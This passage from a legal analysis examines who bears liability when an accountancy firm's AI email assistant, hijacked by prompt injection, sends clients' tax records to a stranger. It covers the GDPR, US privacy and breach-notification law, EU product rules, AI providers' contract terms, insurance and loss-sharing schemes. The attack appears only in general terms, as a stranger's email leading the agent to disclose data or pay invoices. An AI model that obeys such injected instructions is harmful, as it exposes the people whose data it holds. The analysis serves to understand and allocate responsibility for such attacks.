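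The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists the difficulty of assigning these roles among the new risks in its 2026 report on AI agents. WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* says the problem is greatest when several companies supply parts of one agent. Someone is still responsible when the roles are unclear, however. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) quotes a passage stating that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

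### Duties before a leak

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. This resembles Learned Hand's test for negligence, but it applies directly to the developer and the provider, so the clients don't have to persuade a court that a distant software supplier owed them a duty of care, one of the main obstacles to a negligence claim.

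Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, applies only to controllers. By default, the firm must process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. The rule also covers how accessible the data is. The assistant had far more access than a summary required, so the firm probably broke this rule if it could have chosen narrower access. If the product offered only full access, the firm would have to explain why it chose that product. The firm should probably also have written an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when a use of data is likely to create a high risk, particularly with new technology.

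The firm may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of security. It needs a written contract that limits the developer to the firm's documented instructions, commits the developer to the security measures in Article 32 and allows audits. The developer needs the firm's written authorisation to pass data to the model provider, and must impose the same data protection obligations on the provider. If the provider fails to meet them, the developer remains fully liable to the firm. A small accountancy firm will in practice accept the developer's standard contract, but it can't contract out of these requirements.

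The ICO's report describes poorly implemented agents that closely resemble the accountancy firm's assistant. Its examples include systems connected to databases they don't need for their tasks, and systems with no measures to stop their activity or control further sharing of information. *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, notes that the report is expressly not guidance. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that may set a firmer standard, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026).

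The Dutch data protection authority has been more direct. It warned that autonomous agents such as OpenClaw create cybersecurity risks, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns*. OpenClaw, which Shapira and colleagues and Varonis tested, can reach a user's emails, files and online accounts. After that warning, the head of the ICO still described agents as a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*. Neither statement binds a court, but a Dutch firm that connected OpenClaw to its clients' records after the Dutch warning would have trouble arguing that it did not know about the danger.

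Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, the maximum fine for breaches of Articles 25 to 39 is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, which also include security, the maximum is £17.5 million or 4%. These limits are for the most serious cases, and the regulator must consider factors such as the number of people affected, whether the company was negligent, and whether it reported the leak itself.

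### The first 72 hours

A controller must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It can supply the details in stages if it doesn't have them all yet. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people concerned without undue delay. Tax records in a criminal's hands would almost certainly pose a high risk, so the firm would have to tell all 2,000 clients.

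The firm's reporting deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the leak, not from when the assistant sends the message. If the data leaves from the developer's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the developer may notice first. A processor has no fixed deadline but must tell the controller "without undue delay". Their contract can set one, and a firm would be wise to ask for this to help it meet its own deadline.

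The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the Parliament will begin only after it has agreed its own position, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports. As of early November, no right or duty had changed, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The accountancy firm's leak would probably be serious enough to report under either the current or the proposed rules.

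### Who has to compensate the clients

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement of the regulation to compensation. Each client's $200 loss is material damage, so the rules that restrict negligence and product claims for purely financial loss don't apply.

A controller involved in processing that infringes the GDPR is liable for the damage it causes. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or contrary to the controller's lawful instructions. The clients could accuse the developer of both. Its assistant did not check recipients, which was arguably inadequate security under Article 32, and it sent out tax records when the firm had asked for a summary. The developer would reply that the firm had given the assistant permission to send mail and that a stranger caused the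 misuse. That might be a reasonable answer to the accusation about instructions, but it doesn't explain why the assistant didn't check recipients.

The claim against the provider is weaker because the developer's software carried out the search and sent the message. The clients would need to prove that the provider's own security was inadequate, perhaps because its API offered no injection detection. It seems undecided whether a model's poor resistance to injections is a security failure under Article 32 or just a limitation of the product.

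A controller or processor is not liable if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. Those that remain responsible for damage from the same processing are each liable for all of it, as under the product liability directive. If the firm and the developer were both responsible, a client could collect the whole $200 from either. If the firm paid the full $400,000, it could claim back the part that corresponded to the developer's responsibility, but if the developer had no money, the firm would bear the whole loss.

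### Attacks by strangers and the fear of misuse

The firm's obvious defence is that a criminal caused the leak. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered that defence in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In July 2019, the media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued. One, known as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her.

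The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate. The GDPR requires organisations to take measures appropriate to the risk, but not to eliminate it. A national court must examine the actual measures and their practical effects. But the controller must prove that the measures were appropriate, because people whose data leaked could rarely prove the opposite.

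The ruling also means that an outsider's crime does not automatically excuse the controller. If the controller made the breach possible by failing to meet its GDPR obligations, it can avoid liability only by proving that this failure did not cause the damage. This rule matters most when evidence is scarce. If nobody can establish whether an approval step would have stopped the stranger's message, the clients would lose on that point in negligence, but the firm would probably lose on it under Article 82. However, the Court also listed a causal link among the conditions for a claim, so national courts may disagree about how much the clients must show before the burden shifts to the firm.

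A firm could present evidence that it had restricted the assistant's access, required approval for new addresses and investigated the developer's security before buying. In the running case, the firm did neither of the first two, and granting broad access for a narrow task would be hard to defend. A firm that had taken all three steps and still suffered a leak would have a fair chance of winning, since even the best models sometimes follow an injected instruction.

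The Court held that fear of future misuse, such as VB's, can be non-material damage even if nobody has misused the data. She still had to prove that she had suffered such damage, and the national court had to check that her fear was well founded in her circumstances. The Court left the national court to decide whether she should receive the money, according to the press release, Court of Justice of the EU's *Cybercrime* (2023).

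A month later, the same court set a limit in a case against the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn. An employee had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person, and staff recovered it within about half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough for compensation where the recipient never learned what the documents contained. The accountancy firm's clients have a much stronger case because the stranger went looking for their tax records. If a court awarded each of them €100 for a well-founded fear, that would add €200,000 to the compensation for their financial losses.

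These rulings came after the UK left the EU, so they don't bind English courts, but judges can take them into account. In Farley v Paymaster (2025), a dispute over pension statements posted to out-of-date addresses, the Court of Appeal also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can justify compensation.

### California's right to sue

In California, consumers can sue when a business's failure to maintain reasonable security exposes certain unencrypted personal information, such as a name with a Social Security number. Under *Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.150*, each consumer can recover actual damages or statutory damages, whichever is greater. *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) gives the current range for statutory damages as $107 to $799 per consumer per incident. The state adjusts this range for inflation in January of every odd-numbered year, according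 to the legal database Counsel Stack, so the figures are due to change on 1 January 2027.

If all 2,000 clients lived in California and won, each would receive between $200, their actual loss, and $799, for a total of $400,000 to about $1.6 million. Clients who had lost nothing could still claim at least $107 each, without having to prove damage as they would in negligence. Before claiming the fixed sum, a consumer must give the business 30 days to cure the violation if a cure is possible.

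The main weakness of this claim is that the statute covers only certain businesses. Cole and Ocampo put the revenue threshold at $26.625 million a year. A smaller business is covered only if it trades in personal information on a large scale or earns at least half its revenue that way. A firm with 2,000 clients would need to earn more than $13,000 a year from each to pass the revenue threshold, so it is probably exempt. The developer may be larger, but it handled the records on the firm's behalf. The right to sue is aimed at a business that decides how to use consumers' information.

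### Notification laws and the Federal Trade Commission

Every US state requires businesses to notify residents when specified personal information is exposed in a breach. Deadlines vary, and since January 2026 California has required notice within 30 days of discovery, with some exceptions. Generally, the business that owns or licenses the data must notify the people affected, while a supplier that only maintains the data must notify that business. The firm would therefore have to notify its clients, and the developer would have to notify the firm. Notification helps people protect themselves but does not by itself compensate them.

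The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that these can include careless data security, after hackers broke into a hotel company's systems three times. The FTC could act against the developer or the provider even though neither has a contract with the clients. An advertisement promising that an assistant would never share data without permission could be deceptive if the company knew about injection. But individuals can't sue under this law, and the FTC usually can't obtain a civil penalty unless the company has violated a specific rule or an earlier order.

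The FTC's Safeguards Rule applies directly to the accountancy firm because it treats an accountant who prepares income tax returns as a financial institution. The firm must control access to its clients' information and oversee its suppliers' security. Businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some requirements, but they must still notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering a leak that affects at least 500 consumers. The firm could therefore have federal security obligations even if it is too small for California's right to sue to apply.

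### Does an authorised agent's email count as a breach?

The firm might argue that there was no unauthorised access, because its own assistant had permission to read the records and send messages. Meta raised a similar objection over the Instagram takeovers before notifying state officials anyway. The strength of the argument depends on the wording of each law.

| Law | Decisive wording | Does the assistant's message fit? |
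|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A breach of security leading to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" personal data | Yes |
| California's right to sue | "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" | Probably |
| California's notification law | Information "acquired by an unauthorized person" | Yes |
| Florida's notification law | "unauthorized access" of electronic data | Probably |
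| FTC Safeguards Rule | Acquisition without the authorisation of the person the information is about | Yes |

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach also covers accidental loss and disclosure, and regulators routinely treat an email sent to the wrong address as a breach. The firm gave the assistant permission to send mail, but nobody with authority over the records permitted this disclosure.

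California's notification law depends on who received the data. The version for state agencies, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, and the rule for businesses both use the phrase "unauthorised person". The stranger is plainly one, whatever permissions the assistant had. The Safeguards Rule is clearer still, because the test is whether the client authorised the acquisition, and the firm can't give a stranger that permission on the client's behalf.

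The word "access" leaves more room for argument. The firm could read "unauthorized access and" in the text of California's right to sue on FindLaw as a requirement separate from disclosure, then argue that only the assistant had access. The clients have two good replies. The statute concerns unauthorised access to the information, not to the computer, and the stranger gained that access on opening the message. The clients could also read "disclosure" as an alternative that needs no separate access. In Shah v. Capital One (2025), a federal court read the section broadly and let customers sue over website trackers that allegedly sent their data to other companies, without any hacking.

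Florida's law contains an exception for good-faith access by an employee or agent of the business. The firm's assistant is not an agent in the legal sense, and even if it were, the exception does not apply if the information is then used for an unauthorised purpose.

### Security rules for the product itself

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and connected devices. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, but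 the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. According to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, the Commission's simplification proposal would let an incident report under this law also satisfy NIS2, a separate EU law on the security of important sectors.

In the running case, the developer is the manufacturer and would have to report the leak if the Act covers its assistant. The Act clearly covers an assistant that users install as an app, along with the servers the app depends on. It generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website, so the developers of two assistants with the same flaw could have different reporting duties. A small company can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but it still has to report. The firm, as a user, has no reporting duty under the Act.

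The reporting duty depends on real attacks. On the available evidence, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would not have triggered it, because researchers found them and no criminal is known to have used them. It is also unclear how often a manufacturer must report prompt injection. A specific flaw, such as an approved domain that relays data to outsiders, is easy to report and repair. The general tendency of language models to follow instructions in a stranger's text is harder to treat as a single vulnerability, because no patch removes it and new wording may still succeed.

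Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. This describes prompt injection well, but an assistant that summarises an accountant's mail is not normally high-risk, so the requirement would not normally apply to it. An assistant that ranks job applications arriving by email would probably count as high-risk, and its developer would then have to consider instructions hidden in a CV.

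Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them against attack and adequately secure the models and the equipment they run on. This security requirement is aimed more at model theft than at leaks from a customer's mailbox. Providers of general-purpose models must also give developers documentation of a model's capabilities and limitations, with an exception for some open-source models. This duty is more useful here. If a provider knew that its model was unusually vulnerable to prompt injection and left that out of the documentation, the developer would have a good argument for making the provider bear part of the loss.

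## How do contracts and insurance move the loss?

The accountancy firm may owe its 2,000 clients $400,000 and still have a good argument that the developer or the model provider should pay part of it. How much the firm can recover depends heavily on the contracts the businesses accepted before the leak. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic make customers responsible for what their agents do and limit what those customers can claim back. Insurance may cover some of the remaining loss, but ordinary business liability policies often exclude data leaks, and since 2026 some have also excluded generative AI.

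### Who answers for the agent under the providers' terms

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users decide what access and instructions to give agents and are responsible for "actions [agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions and communications. The terms apply to consumers and businesses and prevail over the main contract if the two conflict.

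If OpenAI had supplied the firm's assistant, the firm could argue that the words "on your behalf" exclude the leak, because the assistant sent the tax records for a stranger's benefit and without the firm's authorisation. OpenAI could reply that the clause covers any action by an agent to which the user gave access. That is probably what OpenAI intended, but courts often resolve a real ambiguity against the party that wrote the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide that neither party counts as the drafter, which is meant to prevent this. They also make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the model's output.

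ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates OpenAI's current business agreement to 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* lists an effective date of 17 June 2025 for the version it recorded. The table compares these two agreements with OpenAI's consumer terms.

| Contract | Version | Who answers for the agent | Most the provider owes | Provider's indemnity |
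|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | As recorded in September 2026 | The user | 12 months' payments or $100 | None for leaked data |
| OpenAI, business and API | Effective 1 January 2026 | The customer | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | Intellectual property only |
| Anthropic, business and API | Effective 17 June 2025 | The customer | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property only |

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. If a novelist sues a business customer because a model's output copied a book, the provider may have to defend the customer and pay the judgment. But it has made no such promise for a lawsuit by 2,000 people whose tax records an agent leaked. This may be because the provider chose the training data and can estimate the copyright risk, while the cost of a leak depends on what the customer connects to the model.

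Both providers also disclaim most warranties (promises about how well a product will work). Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that they are error-free. OpenAI does not promise that content in its beta features will be secure, and it excludes those features from its indemnities. A developer that builds a mail assistant on an OpenAI beta feature therefore has even less protection than the table shows.

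The exceptions to OpenAI's business cap include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The May 2025 version of the agreement also allowed claims for indirect losses, which it otherwise excluded, if OpenAI broke its own security commitments. The 12-month cap still applied to those claims. This exception would help if hackers broke into OpenAI's servers, but it may not help when a model follows instructions written by a stranger, because every security measure OpenAI promised could have been working.

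### From the firm to the developer to the provider

The firm's claim against the developer depends on the contract between them. A small developer that wants accountants as customers may have to promise them more than its own supplier promises it. Suppose the developer agrees to keep client records confidential and accepts liability of up to $1 million. After the leak, it owes the firm $400,000. If it spent $20,000 on the provider's API in the past year, it can normally recover no more than $20,000 from the provider, even if it proves that the provider was mostly to blame.

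The mismatch grows if the same email deceives the assistant at 30 firms. The developer then faces 30 claims, but the provider's $20,000 cap applies to its total liability under the contract, not to each claim.

The developer may also have to protect the provider. Anthropic's terms require a customer to defend the company against outsiders' claims related to the customer's "Inputs", meaning whatever the customer or its users submit to the service. In the running case, the developer's software submitted both the stranger's email and the tax records it found in the mailbox. If the clients sued the provider, the provider could therefore ask the developer to pay for its defence and any judgment. The cap doesn't apply to this obligation. The developer would be excused only to the extent that the claim arose from the provider's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement.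 The clients would probably allege a violation of law, so the two companies could dispute the same facts as the original lawsuit.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required customers to cover claims related to their own applications, including mail assistants built on the API. That clause had no similar exception. A developer could therefore owe money both to the firm using its assistant and to OpenAI.

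If the assistant reaches the mailbox through another company's connector, the AI provider's terms leave the developer to seek compensation from that company. Under OpenAI's terms, customers use outside apps at their own risk, and OpenAI accepts no responsibility for data once it reaches an app it doesn't own. Anthropic also accepts no responsibility for third-party features. The connector's maker will have its own terms and can argue that it only carried out a valid request. The developer would have a better claim if the maker had promised to check recipients and the check had failed.

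In an opinion post, the newsletter secureagentics argues that a UK organisation mostly cannot shift the blame for an agent's leak upstream. That is a fair description of the standard contracts, but the post is less accurate about the indemnity. It describes the indemnity as covering claims from customers' use of outputs, whereas Anthropic's wording covers inputs and prohibited uses. The difference may not help much here, because an injected email is an input.

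The post's answer also describes the law too broadly. The developer and the provider can have their own security duties under the GDPR, and no contract between businesses removes them. The post quotes the ICO as accepting that leaving governance to end users is "unlikely to be workable in all cases". The ICO suggests that suppliers may eventually have to build in strong controls before deployment, which would give developers more to rely on than their contracts now do.

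### Where the terms stop working

The clients never agreed to the provider's or the developer's terms, so the liability caps in those contracts do not reduce what the clients can claim under the GDPR or in negligence. The EU's product liability directive separately bars manufacturers from contracting out of liability to injured people.

OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* makes OpenAI liable to its customers for subcontractors that handle personal data, "subject to the limitations of liability" in the main agreement. A developer that signs the addendum has accepted those limitations, but the people whose data leaked did not agree to them.

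A provider that pays the clients could then rely on the developer's indemnity. But an indemnity from a small company is worth only what the company and its insurer can pay. If the developer goes out of business after the leak, the provider may have to bear a loss that its contract assigned to the developer.

The clients did have a contract with the accountancy firm, which may have capped its liability in the engagement letter. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding its duty to provide services to consumers with reasonable care, or from limiting its liability for a breach to less than the price paid. A cap above that price must still be fair. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Neither law protects a client that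 is a company. In California, a contract cannot waive a consumer's rights under the state's privacy statute, though that statute may not cover the firm.

The law gives businesses less protection against one another. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a business that limits its liability for negligence to show that the limit is reasonable. When the limit is a fixed sum, courts consider whether the business had the resources to meet a larger claim and whether it could have insured against one. A large model provider might find a $20,000 cap hard to justify on those grounds, though it could reply that it cannot know what each developer will connect to its model. A British developer might not be able to rely on the Act against Anthropic, whose terms for UK customers specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin.

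American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term they find unconscionable, which usually means that the bargaining process was unfair and the result is harsh. They rarely find terms between businesses unconscionable. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, also prevents a company from limiting its liability for deliberate harm. California courts generally won't enforce an advance release from liability for gross negligence either. Anthropic's liability cap has no written exception for deliberate harm or gross negligence. If a provider was only ordinarily careless, its cap would probably still limit the developer's claims against it.

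### A contract claim over hijacked accounts

Isgur v. Meta tests how far a technology company can rely on its terms after criminals take over its users' accounts. In June 2023, hackers seized Sara Isgur's Facebook account and changed its email address and phone number. The *Class Action Complaint* (Persinger, 2024) alleges that Meta broke promises in its terms, including a promise to work hard to keep its services secure, and gave users no effective way to recover hijacked accounts. The case does not concern a deceived agent, because Isgur lost her account almost three years before Meta announced its AI support assistant.

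Meta's terms cap its liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user paid in the past 12 months, whichever is greater. In the original complaint, Isgur's lawyers asked for the $100 rather than challenging the cap. If the same cap applied separately to each of the 20,225 Instagram accounts in the later chatbot incident, and no holder had paid Meta more than $100 in the past 12 months, the holders could recover at most about $2 million in total through contract claims.

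On 26 January 2026, Judge William Orrick rejected Meta's argument that its terms "definitively preclude" claims by hacked Facebook users, MLex's *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026) reports. But he dismissed the claims, with permission to amend, because the users had not identified a promise that Meta broke, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). The users tried again, relying partly on their right to delete content "at any time", and Meta replied that this right was not an unlimited guarantee (MLex, 2026). At a hearing on 15 July, Orrick indicated that the claims would probably go forward, according to Yuan's *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward* (2026). Letting them proceed would not decide whether Meta owes anyone money, and the July reports describe no final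 ruling.

Another group of users, who sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements, had more success by relying on a specific promise. Judge Jeffrey White let their contract claim proceed because Meta had promised to remove content that "purposefully deceives" people for money, according to Courthouse News Service's *Meta remains on the hook in false advertising suit*. The accountancy firm would likewise be better off with a promise that the assistant will never write to a new address without confirmation than with a general assurance about security. If the assistant wrote to one anyway, the firm could sue for breach of contract without proving carelessness.

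### Which policy would pay for the leak

In the United States, a business's general liability policy normally covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes publishing material that violates someone's privacy. Only the personal and advertising injury coverage could plausibly cover a leak of tax records.

Courts have disagreed about when a data leak counts as publication. In 2014, a New York trial judge held that Sony's insurers did not have to defend it after hackers stole PlayStation users' data, because the hackers, not Sony, had published the data. In Travelers v. Portal Healthcare (2016), a federal appeals court required an insurer to defend a company that had allegedly left patients' records open to anyone who searched for them online. The accountancy firm's leak resembles both cases because a criminal caused it but the firm's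 own assistant sent the message. The insurer could also argue that sending records to one stranger does not publish them.

An exclusion in the firm's insurance policy may rule out cover for the leak. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion in 2014 for the disclosure of confidential or personal information. In January 2026, it added optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to separate policies for harm caused by a company's products. An assistant that writes emails would almost certainly count as generative AI, and courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly. Each exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it to the policy, so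 two firms with the same assistant may have different cover.

A cyber policy is a better fit. It typically pays to investigate a breach, notify the people affected and defend against their claims. The firm's professional indemnity policy might also pay, and the developer may have a similar policy for errors in its software. Whether a cyber policy covers the leak could depend on how it defines a breach. Some policies cover any disclosure the business did not authorise, including disclosure caused by phishing, and that wording fits this leak well. If a policy requires unauthorised access to a computer system, the insurer can argue that the assistant had permission to use the mailbox. A defendant might make a similar argument under the American hacking statute.

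Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance in March 2026. Before buying such a policy, the firm would need to check whether it covers financial loss from leaked data. A policy that only restored what Verisk's exclusions remove would do little for clients who had paid for identity monitoring.

Insurance may also exclude losses that a business agreed by contract to bear. After hackers stole card numbers from the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, the chain owed its payment processor about $1.9 million under their contract. In 2016, a federal court held that the chain's cyber policy did not cover this debt because the policy excluded liability the chain had taken on by contract. A developer that promises to indemnify its model provider could likewise have an uncapped obligation and no insurance for it.

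A company can also put its insurance at risk by misstating its security controls to the insurer. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. If the accountancy firm told its insurer that a person approves every transfer of client records, but the assistant can send them without review, the firm could lose its cover.

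### Deceived employees and deceived programs

Insurers and their customers have long disputed whether "computer fraud" includes tricking an employee by email. In Medidata v. Federal Insurance (2018), staff wired about $4.8 million after receiving emails that appeared to come from the company's president. A federal appeals court held that the loss was covered because the fraudsters had manipulated the email system to disguise the sender. In Apache v. Great American (2016), another appeals court refused cover where criminals had used a phone call and an email to change a supplier's bank details. It considered the email incidental to a payment the company had authorised.

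Many insurers began selling separate cover for "social engineering", often with a much lower limit. Mississippi Silicon Holdings lost just over $1 million to a fraudster posing as a supplier. Its policy provided $1 million for fraudulent computer transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent, but only $100,000 for social engineering. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that the company could recover only $100,000 because its employees knew about and approved the payments.

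An agent could reverse that result. Suppose hidden text makes an agent pay one of the $88,000 invoices that Sublime Security found, and no employee sees the payment. The company could truthfully say that the transfer happened without its knowledge, which Mississippi Silicon could not. The insurer would reply that the company consented in advance by letting the agent make payments. The company's position seems stronger if it had authorised the agent only to read and summarise mail, and weaker if the agent paid routine invoices every day. Requiring a person to approve payments makes the fraud less likely to succeed, but it could also move a successful fraud into the category with the lower limit.

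These policies mainly cover stolen money and property, so the accountancy firm could not normally use one to compensate clients whose records leaked.

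## How might one loss be divided among the three?

If the accountancy firm, the developer and the model provider are all liable for the $400,000 leak, a court would normally divide the loss among them according to fault. For the 2,000 clients, the division may matter less than whether one of the three can't pay. With the invented figures used below, the clients collect $400,000 under one common rule and $260,000 under another.

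No reported decision seems to have divided a loss caused by an injected agent. Courts and regulators have more experience with deceived people, especially those who pay an impostor.

### When a person pays an impostor

In 2015, a federal court in Florida decided who should bear the loss from a fraud over twelve trucks. Arrow Truck Sales had agreed to buy them from Top Quality for $570,000. Fraudsters broke into email accounts at both companies and sent Arrow "updated" payment instructions naming a different beneficiary at an out-of-state bank. Arrow wired the money there, and Top Quality kept the trucks. The court found neither company careless about email security. It still put the whole loss on Arrow, because Arrow should have checked with Top Quality when the new instructions differed from all the earlier ones. Under this approach, known as the "imposter rule", courts in disputes over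 forged emails ask who was in the best position to prevent the payment (Vento, 2021).

The fault was less one-sided when Don Hinds Ford bought twenty Ford Explorers from Beau Townsend Ford for about $736,225. A hacker inside the seller's email account intercepted the buyer's messages, asked for a wire transfer instead of a cheque, and took the money. The trial judge thought both dealers had been careless, but ordered the buyer, which had the cars, to pay again because the seller had never been paid. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), Judge Siler of the federal appeals court called this view "overly simplistic" and sent the case back for a trial on how far each dealer was responsible.

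Siler's opinion endorses two approaches but does not explain what to do when they conflict. Looking for the party in the best position to prevent a fraud suggests that one party should bear the whole loss, as in Arrow's case. Comparing the parties' fault allows a judge to split the loss.

Courts still often put the whole loss on one side. Proskauer's *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Dev. Corp* (2025) describes a California case in which defence lawyers wired a $475,000 injury settlement to someone posing as the plaintiff's lawyer. *Panel Affirms $475K Judgment For Personal Injury Plaintiff In Wire Fraud ‘Scam’* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the appeal court upheld judgment for the plaintiff because the paying side had warning signs and the plaintiff's side had none. The accountancy firm's clients resemble that plaintiff because they had no warning either.

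Failing to pass on a warning can also decide a case. Siler recounts a 2016 decision, Bile v. RREMC, in which the plaintiff's lawyer learned that somebody was trying to divert a $63,000 settlement and did not tell the defendants. Two days later the defendants' law firm paid the impostor, and the court did not make the defendants pay again. A developer that saw an injection succeed against one customer and did not warn the others would be in a similarly weak position.

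The best-position test would probably make the developer pay the entire loss from the leak, because the developer could have added a recipient check cheaply. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses the economic version of this test, which assigns liability to whoever could avoid the accident at the lowest cost. It points out that users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent, or to fix one they do recognise. But the firm could have limited the assistant's access and the provider could have offered better detection, so a court that compared fault would probably not hold the developer solely liable.

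### Three schemes for stolen payments

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E limit how much consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing it is missing normally bears at most $50 of the loss, and one who reports later bears at most $500. The bank bears the rest, even if the consumer carelessly wrote the PIN on the card. If the consumer leaves an unauthorised transfer on a statement unreported for more than 60 days, the limits do not cover later thefts that a report would have prevented.

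The main gap in consumer protection is that a transfer generally counts as authorised if a fraudster persuades the consumer to send it personally. A payment to a stranger by an agent manipulated through prompt injection is harder to classify, because the user gave the agent access to the bank account but did not order the payment. Regulation E's definition of unauthorised transfers excludes those made by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, and it is unclear whether software counts as such a person.

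Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, a business usually bears the loss if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The bank that receives a wire can generally rely on the account number unless it knows that the name doesn't match. In *Powis Parker, Inc. v. Truist Bank* (2024), a customer tried to pay Powis Parker $245,000, but the account belonged to another company. The bank's system matched the number and did not flag the name.

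The United Kingdom covers many of the payments that Regulation E leaves out. Since 7 October 2024, a bank whose customer falls for a scam and sends a domestic payment must normally reimburse the customer within five business days. The bank that received the money pays half, regardless of which bank was more at fault. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets a maximum of £85,000 per claim and lets the sending bank deduct up to £100. The sending bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer is vulnerable. The scheme protects individuals, charities and very small businesses.

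*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Frontier Economics wrote for the Payment Systems Regulator, estimates that these scams took about 21% less money in the scheme's first year than in 2023. Frontier could not fully separate the scheme's effect from other causes, and victims had not yet reported some of the slower scams. But the largest falls came at firms that had previously had the most fraud, suggesting that the scheme contributed. Receiving banks also had a new reason to look for criminals among their own customers, because they now had to pay half. Customers recovered 65% of their losses by value, up from 54%. The regulator reports 97% reimbursement for claims within the scheme, so most of the unrecovered losses come from scams the scheme doesn't cover.

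Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, assigns the whole loss to one party in a set order instead of dividing it by percentage. If the bank breached a duty, it is expected to repay the victim's whole loss. If the bank complied but the telecom company breached a duty, the telecom company pays it all. If both complied, the victim receives nothing under the framework, though Mondaq notes that the victim can still go to a disputes body or court.

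The duties are specific enough to check whether a company met them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) lists five for banks, including a 12-hour wait before high-risk activity on a newly activated security token and a block or hold on transactions that rapidly drain an account. Telecom companies have three, including scanning text messages for known malicious links. Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, explains that banks come first because they look after customers' money, while telecom companies have a supporting role.

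This precision can leave victims bearing losses. Singapore's Leader of the Opposition (2023) published a parliamentary question about whether many would remain uncompensated because banks that met their set duties would pay nothing. The framework also covers only phishing that leads to unauthorised transactions. Gan's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) reports that victims had made or authorised the transfers themselves in 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025.

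A similar order for email agents might require developers to check recipients and providers to offer injection detection. The developer in the running case would then owe the full $400,000, and the provider would owe nothing, even if its model was unusually easy to trick. If the two split the loss equally, each would owe $200,000 regardless of fault.

### What does not carry over to a leak

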